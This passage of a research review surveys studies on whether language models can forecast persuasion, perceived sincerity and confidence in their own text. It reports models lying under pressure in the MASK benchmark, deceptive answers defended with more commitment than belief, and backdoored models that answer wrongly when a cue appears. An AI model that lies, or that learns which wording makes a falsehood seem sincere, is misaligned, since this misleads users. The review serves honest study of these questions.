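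Shen and colleagues have some of the data needed to compare the forecasters on another model's conversations. They repeated the experiment with 115 new people and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the persuader, and found almost the same average size of shift, 15.8 points compared with 15.7. But 115 people are far too few to detect a lead of 0.02.

### Why manipulative language is a poor guide

Shen and colleagues found that measures taken from existing tools for detecting manipulation in text correlated weakly or not at all with how far people's beliefs moved. They had GPT-4o apply the prompts behind several of these tools to all 1,035 conversations. Eight of the nine resulting measures, including truthfulness and the use of unethical strategies, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift. The ninth, a simple rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation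 of 0.14.

Some persuasion tactics can backfire. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that people were less likely to move towards a model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. A tool that treats all tactics alike therefore combines effects that partly cancel out. The direction of cause is unclear, because a model may resort to guilt after the person resists.

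Comparing these tools with the forecasts is somewhat unfair to the tools. The forecasters knew each person's starting belief and were scored on predicting whether it went up or down. The detectors didn't have the starting belief, and the researchers compared their scores with the size of the shift regardless of direction. Even so, the result separates the ability to recognize manipulation from the ability to predict persuasion. A model might recognize that its draft is manipulative without knowing whether it will work, or see nothing wrong with a mild suggestion that changes someone's mind.

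### Judging single replies

Predicting whether a single reply will persuade is harder, because the forecaster can't see how the reader responds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair from the same post, in which one reply earned a delta and the other didn't. They asked eight models about each reply separately. People wrote all the replies, so the study tests how well models judge people's arguments rather than their own.

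The models first played the poster and labeled each reply by whether it had changed "their" view. Their agreement with the real posters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, the models were right 54% to 59% of the time. They agreed with each other much more than with people.

The models also differed greatly in how often they found a reply convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. But when the researchers changed the models' role to an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction, all eight predicted fewer successes, and Gemini's figure fell from 80% to 20%. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 54% to 53%. The lower predictions may reflect a sensible assumption that most replies on such a forum fail, although that wasn't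 true of this sample. Either way, a developer who reworded the question could switch Gemini from predicting that most replies succeed to predicting that most fail.

To find out what the models were responding to, Chen and colleagues examined how features of the posts and replies related to success. In the table, a number above 1 means that a feature goes with more persuasion, and a number below 1 means less.

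| Feature | Effect on people | Effect on models playing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that weren't in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

People and models both favored long replies with links. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply made a new point, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Assertive wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no clear effect on the models' judgments. A model that chose its arguments based on such judgments would tend to repeat the reader's own terms and leave out new points that might have convinced them.

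Chen and colleagues also conclude that models give too little weight to emotion. Replies that relied on emotional appeals alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of models, though there were only about 60 such replies because few people argue from emotion alone. Anthropic's study found that logic and evidence, including made-up evidence, persuaded readers better than rhetorical and emotional language, so giving emotion less weight isn't obviously wrong in general.

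Deltas are also an imperfect standard. *Change My View?* (2026), which used models to forecast outcomes on the same forum, points out that a delta is one person's yes-or-no signal and almost certainly misses smaller changes of mind. A delta can also mean anything from a complete reversal to a minor concession. Nobody knows how often a second person with the same opinion would have reacted the same way as the poster, so the best achievable accuracy may be well below 100%.

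Pohl and colleagues had 391 participants each read three Reddit comments on each of three topics, such as universal basic income. Participants rated their own opinion before and after reading, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, then did the same while role-playing each participant, given the person's background, personality scores and real starting opinion.

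The models' rankings were essentially uncorrelated with those of the people they were playing (average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02). But the comment one person found most convincing was often the one another found least convincing, while each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was playing. If people's tastes in arguments differ this much, no forecaster could have done well without knowing much more about each reader. The models' main error was to rank comments as if some were convincing to nearly everyone.

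The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Real readers tended either to keep their opinion or to change it a lot, so the models did not simulate them accurately. Predicting a small change for everyone is still a reasonable forecast, because it is the safest guess when nothing distinguishes the readers who will change their minds from those who won't.

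Prediction has therefore improved less since 2024 than one might expect from two years of better models. Models can now predict belief shifts moderately well when they are given the whole conversation and the person's starting belief. They still do little better than chance at predicting an individual's reaction to a single piece of writing, which is where Anthropic first reported the problem. The explanation has changed, however, and much of the difficulty now seems to come from how differently people react.

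### Simulated readers

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked how these differences developed. GPT-5 tried to persuade people in conversations of a few turns, and most participants reported their belief after each GPT-5 message. In the 84 conversations that the researchers sorted by pattern, about half of the people ended with roughly the same belief they started with. The other half changed their belief by about 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then moved partway back.

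The researchers also built a simulated reader with a small network of beliefs about a topic, such as whether short videos harm attention and whether social media makes people stupid. A language model breaks each message into separate arguments, fixed rules adjust the beliefs, and the language model writes a reply that fits the adjusted beliefs. The researchers compared this simulated reader with a plain language model playing the reader.

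An LLM judge scored the network's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the plain model's. No people rated the conversations, so the scores mainly reflect what the judge treats as humanlike. A test against 76 real participants, on one topic, separated the network from the plain model less clearly. The researchers compared each simulator's final beliefs with those of a person who had started from similar ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the plain model. Using another real person as the prediction gave an error of 0.151, but one person's reaction is a noisy guide to another's, so this doesn't show that the simulators are better than people at forecasting.

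Another test exposed a clearer fault in the plain model. Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a program that repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The repetition moved the plain model's beliefs about 8 points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, it moved them by 89 points, while GPT-5 had moved them by less than one. Repetition moved the network's beliefs less than GPT-5 did. The researchers didn't try the repeating program on people, but it is hard to believe that people would find it more convincing than an argument. A model that tests its drafts on an imagined reader could therefore badly overrate a weak draft, and anyone who used such simulated readers to train a persuasive model would face the same problem.

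### Debaters who both expect to win

Few studies have asked a model how persuasive its own text will be. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) did this in 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one the model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

The two sides' chances of winning a debate must add up to 100%, so debaters' estimates of their own chances should average 50%. An average above that is overconfidence, which Prasad and Nguyen could measure without knowing who won any of the debates.

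They also had each model debate an identical copy of itself, and told it that its opponent was a copy. In one version they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they asked it to make its estimates public.

| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both sides above 75 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 62% of debates |
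| An identical copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35% |
| A copy, with the 50% chance stated | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| A copy, with public estimates | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33% |

Against different models, the bias grew from 23 points, before either side had seen the other's case, to 33 points at the end. A model has no reason to expect an advantage against a copy of itself, yet its average estimate still began at 64 and rose to 75. Telling the models the correct answer brought the average opening estimate to exactly 50, but partly because high and low estimates canceled out, such as GPT-4o-mini's average of 57 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 36.

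Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The models' opening estimate was close to this against a copy of themselves and about 8 points higher against a different model. People's estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8 for models facing different opponents. Prasad and Nguyen infer that people adjust more to the situation. The wider spread doesn't show that people adjusted accurately, and the models may have had less to adjust to, because the researchers matched many of them with opponents that had similar records.

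The study can't show how well, if at all, models can tell which debates they are winning, since that would require trustworthy verdicts. The judges were six LLMs (two copies each of three models), and they were unanimous in only 38% of the debates. They also gave 72% of the victories to the side opposing the motion, although the researchers had tried to make the motions balanced. Prasad and Nguyen therefore set the verdicts aside.

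The format may also have inflated the estimates. Each model gave its estimate after seeing its own latest speech but not the opponent's, so its strongest points were always still unanswered. The instructions for the rebuttal and final speeches also required it to explain why its side was winning. We have already seen models act in line with a statement because it was still in the conversation, and a debater that has just written "we win on every major point" may rate its chances higher for the same reason.

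Two variations support this explanation. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider how either side could win, the models' estimates of their own chances rose by only 3 points over the debate, from 67 to 70. When they told models that their opponent, in fact a copy, was highly skilled, the estimates rose by 7 points instead of 11. In both cases the opening estimates stayed well above 50, so the models were still overconfident, but their overconfidence grew less during the debate.

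## Sounding honest, sounding confident and being believed

A belief shift shows only that readers moved towards a claim, and a chatbot can cause one by telling the truth, making an honest mistake or lying. Suppose the shopkeeper asks about the rent, and the chatbot replies, "It's normal for that street." This raises four questions, whose answers can combine in many ways: whether the rent is normal, whether the model believes it is, whether readers think the model is sincere, and whether they end up believing the claim.

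| Case | Claim is true | Model holds it true | Readers think the model sincere | Readers believe the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Successful lie | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lie that readers see through | No | No | No | No |
| Lie that happens to be true | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Truth that sounds like a sales pitch | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sincere but unconvincing truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

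Whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believes and intends, not on how readers take it. The LLM judge in *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, counts a true statement as a lie if the model believed it was false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition of deception as a deliberate attempt to mislead, "whether successful or not". An outward self-model concerns only how the model's outputs come across to readers. A model can lie without one, but it will lie more effectively if it can predict which wording of a false claim will seem sincere.

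### What counts as a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent to make a receiver believe it. If a model believes an apartment's rent is normal and says so, but the rent is twice the going rate, the statement is inaccurate but not a lie.

To apply this definition, researchers need to know what a model believes. Ren and colleagues take its belief to be the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They wrote 1,500 test items about checkable facts, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and tested each model in three steps:

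1. They put the model under pressure to say something false. For example, a prompt might have it draft a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass.
2. They asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions.
3. An LLM judge worked out which answer each response committed to, and a program compared the answers.

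If the model's neutral answers conflicted, the researchers recorded that it had no belief and so couldn't be lying. If it avoided the issue under pressure, they recorded an evasion instead of a lie.

Among ten well-known models, the rate of lying ranged from 27% of items for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting result is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

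The method has limits. A model that told the same lie in neutral settings would count as honest but mistaken. Ren and colleagues also built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and didn't check for it in each response, so a model that treats a press statement as harmless role-play still counts as lying. To support their labels, they took GPT-4o out of its role after each response and asked it about what it had said. Excluding evasions, its admissions and denials matched the labels 83.6% of the time, so GPT-4o could usually tell that it had said something false. The researchers also labeled 150 examples by hand to check the LLM judge. But they didn't have anyone rate how sincere or believable the statements were, so MASK doesn't show whether the lies would have fooled people.

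### Confidence that readers can't see

A model can also mislead people without lying, by sounding surer than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between how confident models are in their answers and how confident readers are in those answers. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, but the models it tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are older.

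GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose, from A to D. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

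Next, each model wrote an explanation of its answer. Then 301 people in the US read the questions and explanations, without seeing any of the probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers.

Steyvers and colleagues scored both sets of estimates in two ways. To calculate the *calibration error*, they sorted the estimates into bands, such as 80% to 100%, and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right:

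$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average estimate}_m - \text{share right}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of estimates in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. If readers say 90% for a group of answers and only 60% are right, that group's error is 0.3. Overestimates in one band can't cancel underestimates in another, as they can when we calculate bias. The second score, the *AUC*, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

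| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

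With the default explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*. It was large for the multiple-choice questions, where readers mostly overestimated the models, and small for GPT-4o mini's trivia answers.

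Readers may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. To cover the full range of model confidence, the researchers included an unusually large number of questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a large trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the questions that readers saw. A reader who had a reasonable idea of how often such models are right would therefore have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

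Readers also had little to go on except the explanations. In the multiple-choice experiments, they answered the questions themselves and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### What makes an answer sound confident

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. The researchers also varied the length, using full explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

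As one would hope, readers gave their lowest estimates of the model's reliability after "not sure" and their highest after "sure". But longer explanations also raised their estimates, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for full explanations of about a hundred words and 0.57 for bare statements, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence, with "not sure" for low probabilities and "sure" for high ones. Matching closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap between readers and model for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. It also closed about 70% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and half for PaLM 2, while readers of GPT-4o mini's answers were better calibrated than the model.

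These figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers reused their existing ratings rather than showing matched explanations to new readers. They kept the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, and chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than the 0.59 for default explanations.

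A model doesn't need a sophisticated understanding of readers to match its wording to its confidence, since people took "I am not sure" at face value. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the models sounded so sure by default because preference training favors detailed, convincing explanations, or because a model that has committed to an answer then writes whatever best supports it. Their instructions may have encouraged the second tendency, because they gave the model its answer and asked for an explanation. The researchers didn't ask any model how confident its explanation would make readers, so the models may have been unable to tell, or they may have been able to but had no reason to use that ability.

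No one seems to have directly replicated this with newer models, but some later work suggests the same. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

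The remedy may also be harder to apply outside the experiment. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that people's reactions to a model's expressions of doubt depend heavily on the phrasing, and that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. Commercial services often don't reveal a model's probabilities, so a developer might have to rely on the confidence the model states. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence averaged 88% when accuracy was 79%. Wording that matched this stated confidence would pass the overconfidence on to readers.

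A direct test of whether models know how sure they sound would need readers' judgments of many different hedges. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a large collection of hedges with human annotations, which could be used for such a test.

### Belief and commitment in deceptive answers

A speaker can doubt a claim and still defend it firmly. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models gave an answer, then rated how likely it was to be factually correct (*belief*) and how confidently they could defend it if challenged (*commitment*). Each rating used a ten-category scale, converted to scores from 0.05 to 0.95. The *belief-commitment gap* is the commitment score minus the belief score.

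In the main experiments, three open models (Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B) responded to 334 items from MASK and 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench, which gives models conflicting motives in settings such as business and healthcare. GPT-5 Nano then read each model's reasoning and answer, but not its ratings, and labeled the response deceptive if there was clear evidence of an attempt to mislead. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators, although stricter LLM judges flagged fewer responses.

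The table shows Qwen's and GLM's average ratings when the researchers' instructions didn't ask for a false answer.

| Model and test | Deceptive: commitment | Deceptive: belief | Deceptive: gap | Other: commitment | Other: belief | Other: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.56 | 0.35 | +0.21 | 0.74 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.46 | 0.26 | +0.21 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
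| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.61 | 0.58 | +0.03 | 0.63 | 0.80 | −0.17 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.57 | 0.26 | +0.31 | 0.64 | 0.75 | −0.11 |

(Asad and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.)

The models' commitment to an answer, meaning their willingness to defend it, was higher than their belief in it when the answer was deceptive and lower when it wasn't. Despite the paper's title, they didn't report more confidence when they were deceptive. They were less willing to defend deceptive answers than other answers, but their belief in deceptive answers fell even further. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. GPT-OSS mostly didn't, but it produced only about 25 to 30 usable deceptive answers in each comparison.

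When the researchers told the three main models to give false answers, average belief in the deceptive answers was at most 0.12, while commitment ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. Adding an instruction to express maximum certainty raised Qwen's commitment on a set of ethical dilemmas from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief stayed below 0.1. Part of that increase came from Qwen following the instruction, which also told models to report the highest confidence they could justify.

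Even when no deception is involved, a single confidence rating may mix a model's belief that an answer is right with its readiness to stand by it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had four models answer questions, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When a chatbot says it is 90% sure that signing a lease is a mistake, the figure may partly reflect how ready it is to stand by that advice.

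### Why these ratings don't establish belief

A model that has just followed an instruction to give a false answer may rate that answer "almost certainly incorrect" only because it was asked for a false one. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model the question and its answer again in a new conversation, without the original instructions or reasoning. Among the answers Qwen and GLM had given without being asked for a falsehood, average belief was between 0.16 and 0.56 for deceptive answers and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the rest. The low ratings therefore don't depend on the original instructions.

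But in the new conversation the model could read and judge the answer as any reader might. Its low rating shows that it can recognize the answer as doubtful, but it may not have doubted the answer while writing it. "Factually correct" is also an awkward standard for the ethical dilemmas, where the answer is a choice between two courses of action.

Results can also depend on how a model is asked. When Asad and colleagues used the probability that GLM assigned to "true" in a one-word verdict, the averages for groups of deceptive answers ranged from 0.57 to 0.89. On the ten-category scale, they ranged from 0.17 to 0.56. The researchers reasonably treat the one-word measure as unreliable for GLM, but they had no independent record of what GLM believed against which to check either self-report. Apparent authorship can also affect confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own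 Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's.

The hardest case involves models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a particular cue sets off. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name. Versions of Gemma and Qwen with this backdoor rated their false answers as 0.84 and 0.87 likely to be true, and Asad and colleagues conclude that the models behave as though they believe these answers. But the same models answered correctly when the name was absent. A method like MASK's, which compares a model's statement with its answers in neutral conditions, would therefore classify the false answers as contradicting the models' beliefs. The two methods give conflicting results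 for the same reply, and neither is obviously right.

Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't directly establish an internal belief or show that a model would stand by its answer if challenged. Low reported belief still separated deceptive answers from others when the models weren't asked for falsehoods, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM. It did about as well as guessing on the backdoored Qwen.

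### How confident the answers sounded

Asad and colleagues also collected readers' impressions, so their study comes closest to testing whether models know how confident they sound. Twenty-two students rated how confident the models' answers sounded, regardless of whether the answers were right. Across 231 answers, these ratings correlated at 0.32 with the models' own commitment ratings. On a ten-point scale, the models' ratings averaged 6.6 and the students' 7.6.

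The models rated how well they could defend an answer, not how confident it would sound, and a well-defended answer can sound tentative. If we treat these commitment ratings as forecasts of the students' confidence ratings, they distinguished modestly well between answers that sounded more and less confident, and were about a point too low. Some of that gap may come from converting the students' ratings from a five-point scale to a ten-point one. The students also saw each model's reasoning, which ordinary users often don't.

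Answers that the students judged deceptive sounded almost as confident to them as the rest (7.4 compared with 7.9). Models reported doubt when asked, but it was apparently hard to notice in their answers.

In another test, students compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt and picked the one more likely to influence them. In the 47 cases where the models' commitment ratings differed and the student had a preference, the student picked the answer with the higher rating 37 times. However, one answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a version trained to favor unethical choices. This training also raised commitment in most conditions, so the students may have been responding to some other change it made to the model's writing.

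### Signals of trustworthiness inside models

A model might represent how trustworthy a text seems even if its output doesn't mention it. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used probes to look for such representations. As a model processes a text, its components produce lists of numbers called *activations*. To build a probe, researchers collect the activations $h$ for many labeled texts, then fit weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $w \cdot h + c$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the activations must contain information about the label.

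Yeo and colleagues used 1,400 people's accounts of things they had bought, along with readers' ratings of how trustworthy each account seemed. They counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as high. They fed the accounts to three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained a separate probe on each *attention head*, a component that combines information from different parts of a text, to predict whether the rating was high. The best probe was right 66.5% of the time for Llama 3.1, 66.9% for Mistral and 61.8% for Qwen 2.5.

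These figures are less impressive than they look because each is the best of roughly 800 to 1,000 probes. If 1,000 independent probes guessed at random on 280 test texts split evenly between the labels, the best would be right about 60% of the time. Qwen's result is barely better than that. Luck is a less likely explanation for the Llama and Mistral results, but the probes may have detected something that correlates with trustworthiness, not trustworthiness itself. Probes also did well at detecting whether the writer felt certain, fairly treated or joyful, and readers may trust satisfied customers more.

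Yeo and colleagues conclude that models learn these signals in pretraining. But all three models had also been trained to follow instructions after pretraining, so the experiment can't show when they learned the signals. A successful probe also doesn't show that a model uses the information when it writes. And since people wrote all the accounts, the study doesn't test whether models register how trustworthy their own text will seem.

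Asad and colleagues used probes to study whether a model recognizes deception in its own answers. The probes detected this recognition in the model's activations with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96, but the researchers found no evidence that it was active while the model was writing. As with the ratings of belief, the model may recognize a deceptive answer only when it reads the answer back.

### Predicting whether readers will notice a lie

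A limited search found no studies in which a model predicts whether people will find its own answer honest or detect its lie. Some research on games comes close. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), an LLM tried to identify the secret killers from transcripts of the party game Mafia, and did worse when the players were models than when they were people. The researchers infer that models are better at deceiving than people, but note that the models' longer transcripts may have overwhelmed the detector. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measured how accusations in a similar game, Werewolf, changed observers' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. In both studies, the audience was made up of models, and the players didn't predict its reactions.

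Asad and colleagues also had Qwen judge whether its own answers were deceptive. It identified 88% to 95% of the deceptive ones, and 95% to 99% after the training that made it favor unethical choices. But Qwen had access to the reasoning behind each answer, which may state that the answer is false. A user who sees only "It's normal for that street" doesn't have that clue. A model that treats its reasoning as visible to readers could overestimate how obvious its lies are, as human liars do.

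Researchers could check this by showing Qwen its deceptive answers, once with the reasoning and once without, and having it predict what share of readers who see only the answers will call each one deceptive. They would need new readers for this, since the students in the original study also saw the reasoning. If Qwen predicted a higher share when shown the reasoning, its predictions would be relying on information those readers don't have.

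## What users think during real conversations

Most of the readers described so far judged text because a researcher asked them to. Someone who asks a chatbot about the lease on their shop wants to know what to do about the shop, and usually nobody asks them what they thought of the reply. Researchers can learn more about such readers by observing people doing their own tasks, but they then have less control over what people ask and who reads which reply.

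### Private notes on chatbots' replies

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online and had them write notes as they talked to a chatbot, which never saw the notes. Each person chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes for each. Each used one of 20 models without knowing which. They could note why they had sent a message, and where and why a reply satisfied or dissatisfied them. The full collection has 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes.

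In 72.2% of the notes about replies, users clearly approved, and in 3.4% they approved but wanted a small change. The rest were complaints about missing or irrelevant content (11.9% of all notes about replies), style (6.4%), or replies that were too long, detailed or broad (6.1%).

Users left much of their reaction to a reply out of their next message. An LLM judge scored how well the next message conveyed the reaction, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.00. Most users carried on with the task whether or not they liked the reply.

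### How well models inferred the reactions

Jin and colleagues had three leading models try to infer the notes. Each model read the conversation up to and including the reply, plus the user's next message if there was one, and wrote one sentence in the user's voice. A different model compared this sentence with the real note and scored the match from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (the same meaning).

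| Model | Why the user wrote a message | How the user reacted to a reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

(GPT-5.4 scored the other two models and they scored GPT-5.4, so only Gemini and Claude had the same judge.)

In one failure, a user about to go to the gym asked for a quick meal. The chatbot suggested bowls that included microwaveable rice, and the user replied that they had no microwave and asked for other ideas. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user liked the practical advice but was unhappy that part of it didn't work for them. The user's note contained only praise, beginning "Wow. Very detailed and organized". The judge scored GPT-5.4's sentence 1 out of 5, which seems harsh given that half of it was about the user liking the advice.

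Gemini made the opposite mistake with a user who had asked for a three-day workout plan and received one padded with nutrition and cardio tips. Gemini inferred that the user was satisfied because their next message asked for a diet plan, but the user had privately complained about the extras. In both cases, the next message misled the model. Jin and colleagues included that message because they thought it often gave the best clue, and they don't report how the models performed without it.

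The three models were mostly judging replies written by other models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each account for about 15% of the notes in the collection, and Claude Opus 4.6 for 7%. If the test drew on the notes evenly, each model judged its own replies at about those rates. Jin and colleagues don't separate the results by which model wrote the reply, but their data would allow a cross-rating comparison like the one Choi and colleagues made for relationship advice.

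The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Nearly three-quarters of reactions were positive, so a model that wrote "I like how clear and detailed this is" every time might have scored quite well. A low score could mean that a model misjudged whether the user was pleased, or only that it got the reason wrong. No people attempted the task, so 2.54 could be close to the best that anyone could do from the conversation alone.

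### One reader for each reply

The main advantage of asking the person who needed the answer is that they know what they wanted. An outside rater could have judged whether the workout plan was clear, but couldn't have known that this user wanted only the plan. The disadvantage is that only one person reacted to each reply, so researchers can't tell what the highest achievable score would be. The deltas on ChangeMyView have the same limitation.

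Clear approval ranged from about 55% of reactions for gpt-oss-120b to just over 80% for the best-liked models. Comparisons between models are uncertain, though, because each model answered different requests from different people, and many models had only 30 to 36 users. A laboratory study could have shown everyone replies to the same request.

Writing the notes may also have changed what people thought. Jin and colleagues point out that people who expect to explain their reactions may form clearer or more extreme ones. The instructions asked people where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, and warned that the researchers would evaluate the quality of the notes, so some participants may have looked for things to say. Participants brought their own tasks, but a paid ten-minute session has lower stakes than a real decision about a lease.

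Researchers could combine both approaches by showing several outside readers the same conversations and asking them to guess the original user's note. The readers' accuracy would show how much an attentive person can infer, which would be a fairer standard for a model than matching the user's note perfectly.

### What shows in the next message

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how well a detector can identify a user's dissatisfaction with a reply from their next message. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% directly followed one of these replies.

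Each detector ranked the messages by how likely they were to follow an unsatisfying reply. If a researcher flags messages from the top of the ranking down, *precision* is the share of flagged messages that followed an unsatisfying reply. The scores in the table average the precision from the point where the researcher has caught a few of these messages to the point where all are caught. A random ranking would score about 17.8% and a perfect one 100%.

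| Detector | ChatGPT's reply only | User's next message only | Reply and next message | User's last two messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| BERT-small, trained on the task | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Unusual-message detector | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

(BERT-small is a small language model. The last row is a statistical method that looks for text unlike the rest, using a representation of the text from an OpenAI model.)

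The first column is the closest to a forecast of how a reply will come across, and GPT-5.1 did little better than chance there. It was judging replies from other versions of ChatGPT, not its own, and it didn't see the request that each reply answered, which makes the task very hard. BERT-small's higher score suggests that the replies contain some useful clues. But messages from the same conversation could appear in both its training and test data, so it may partly have learned which conversations went badly.

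Adding the reply made GPT-5.1 worse at interpreting the user's message. In one example, a user followed programming advice with a line of code that seemed barely related, and GPT-5.1 mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction.

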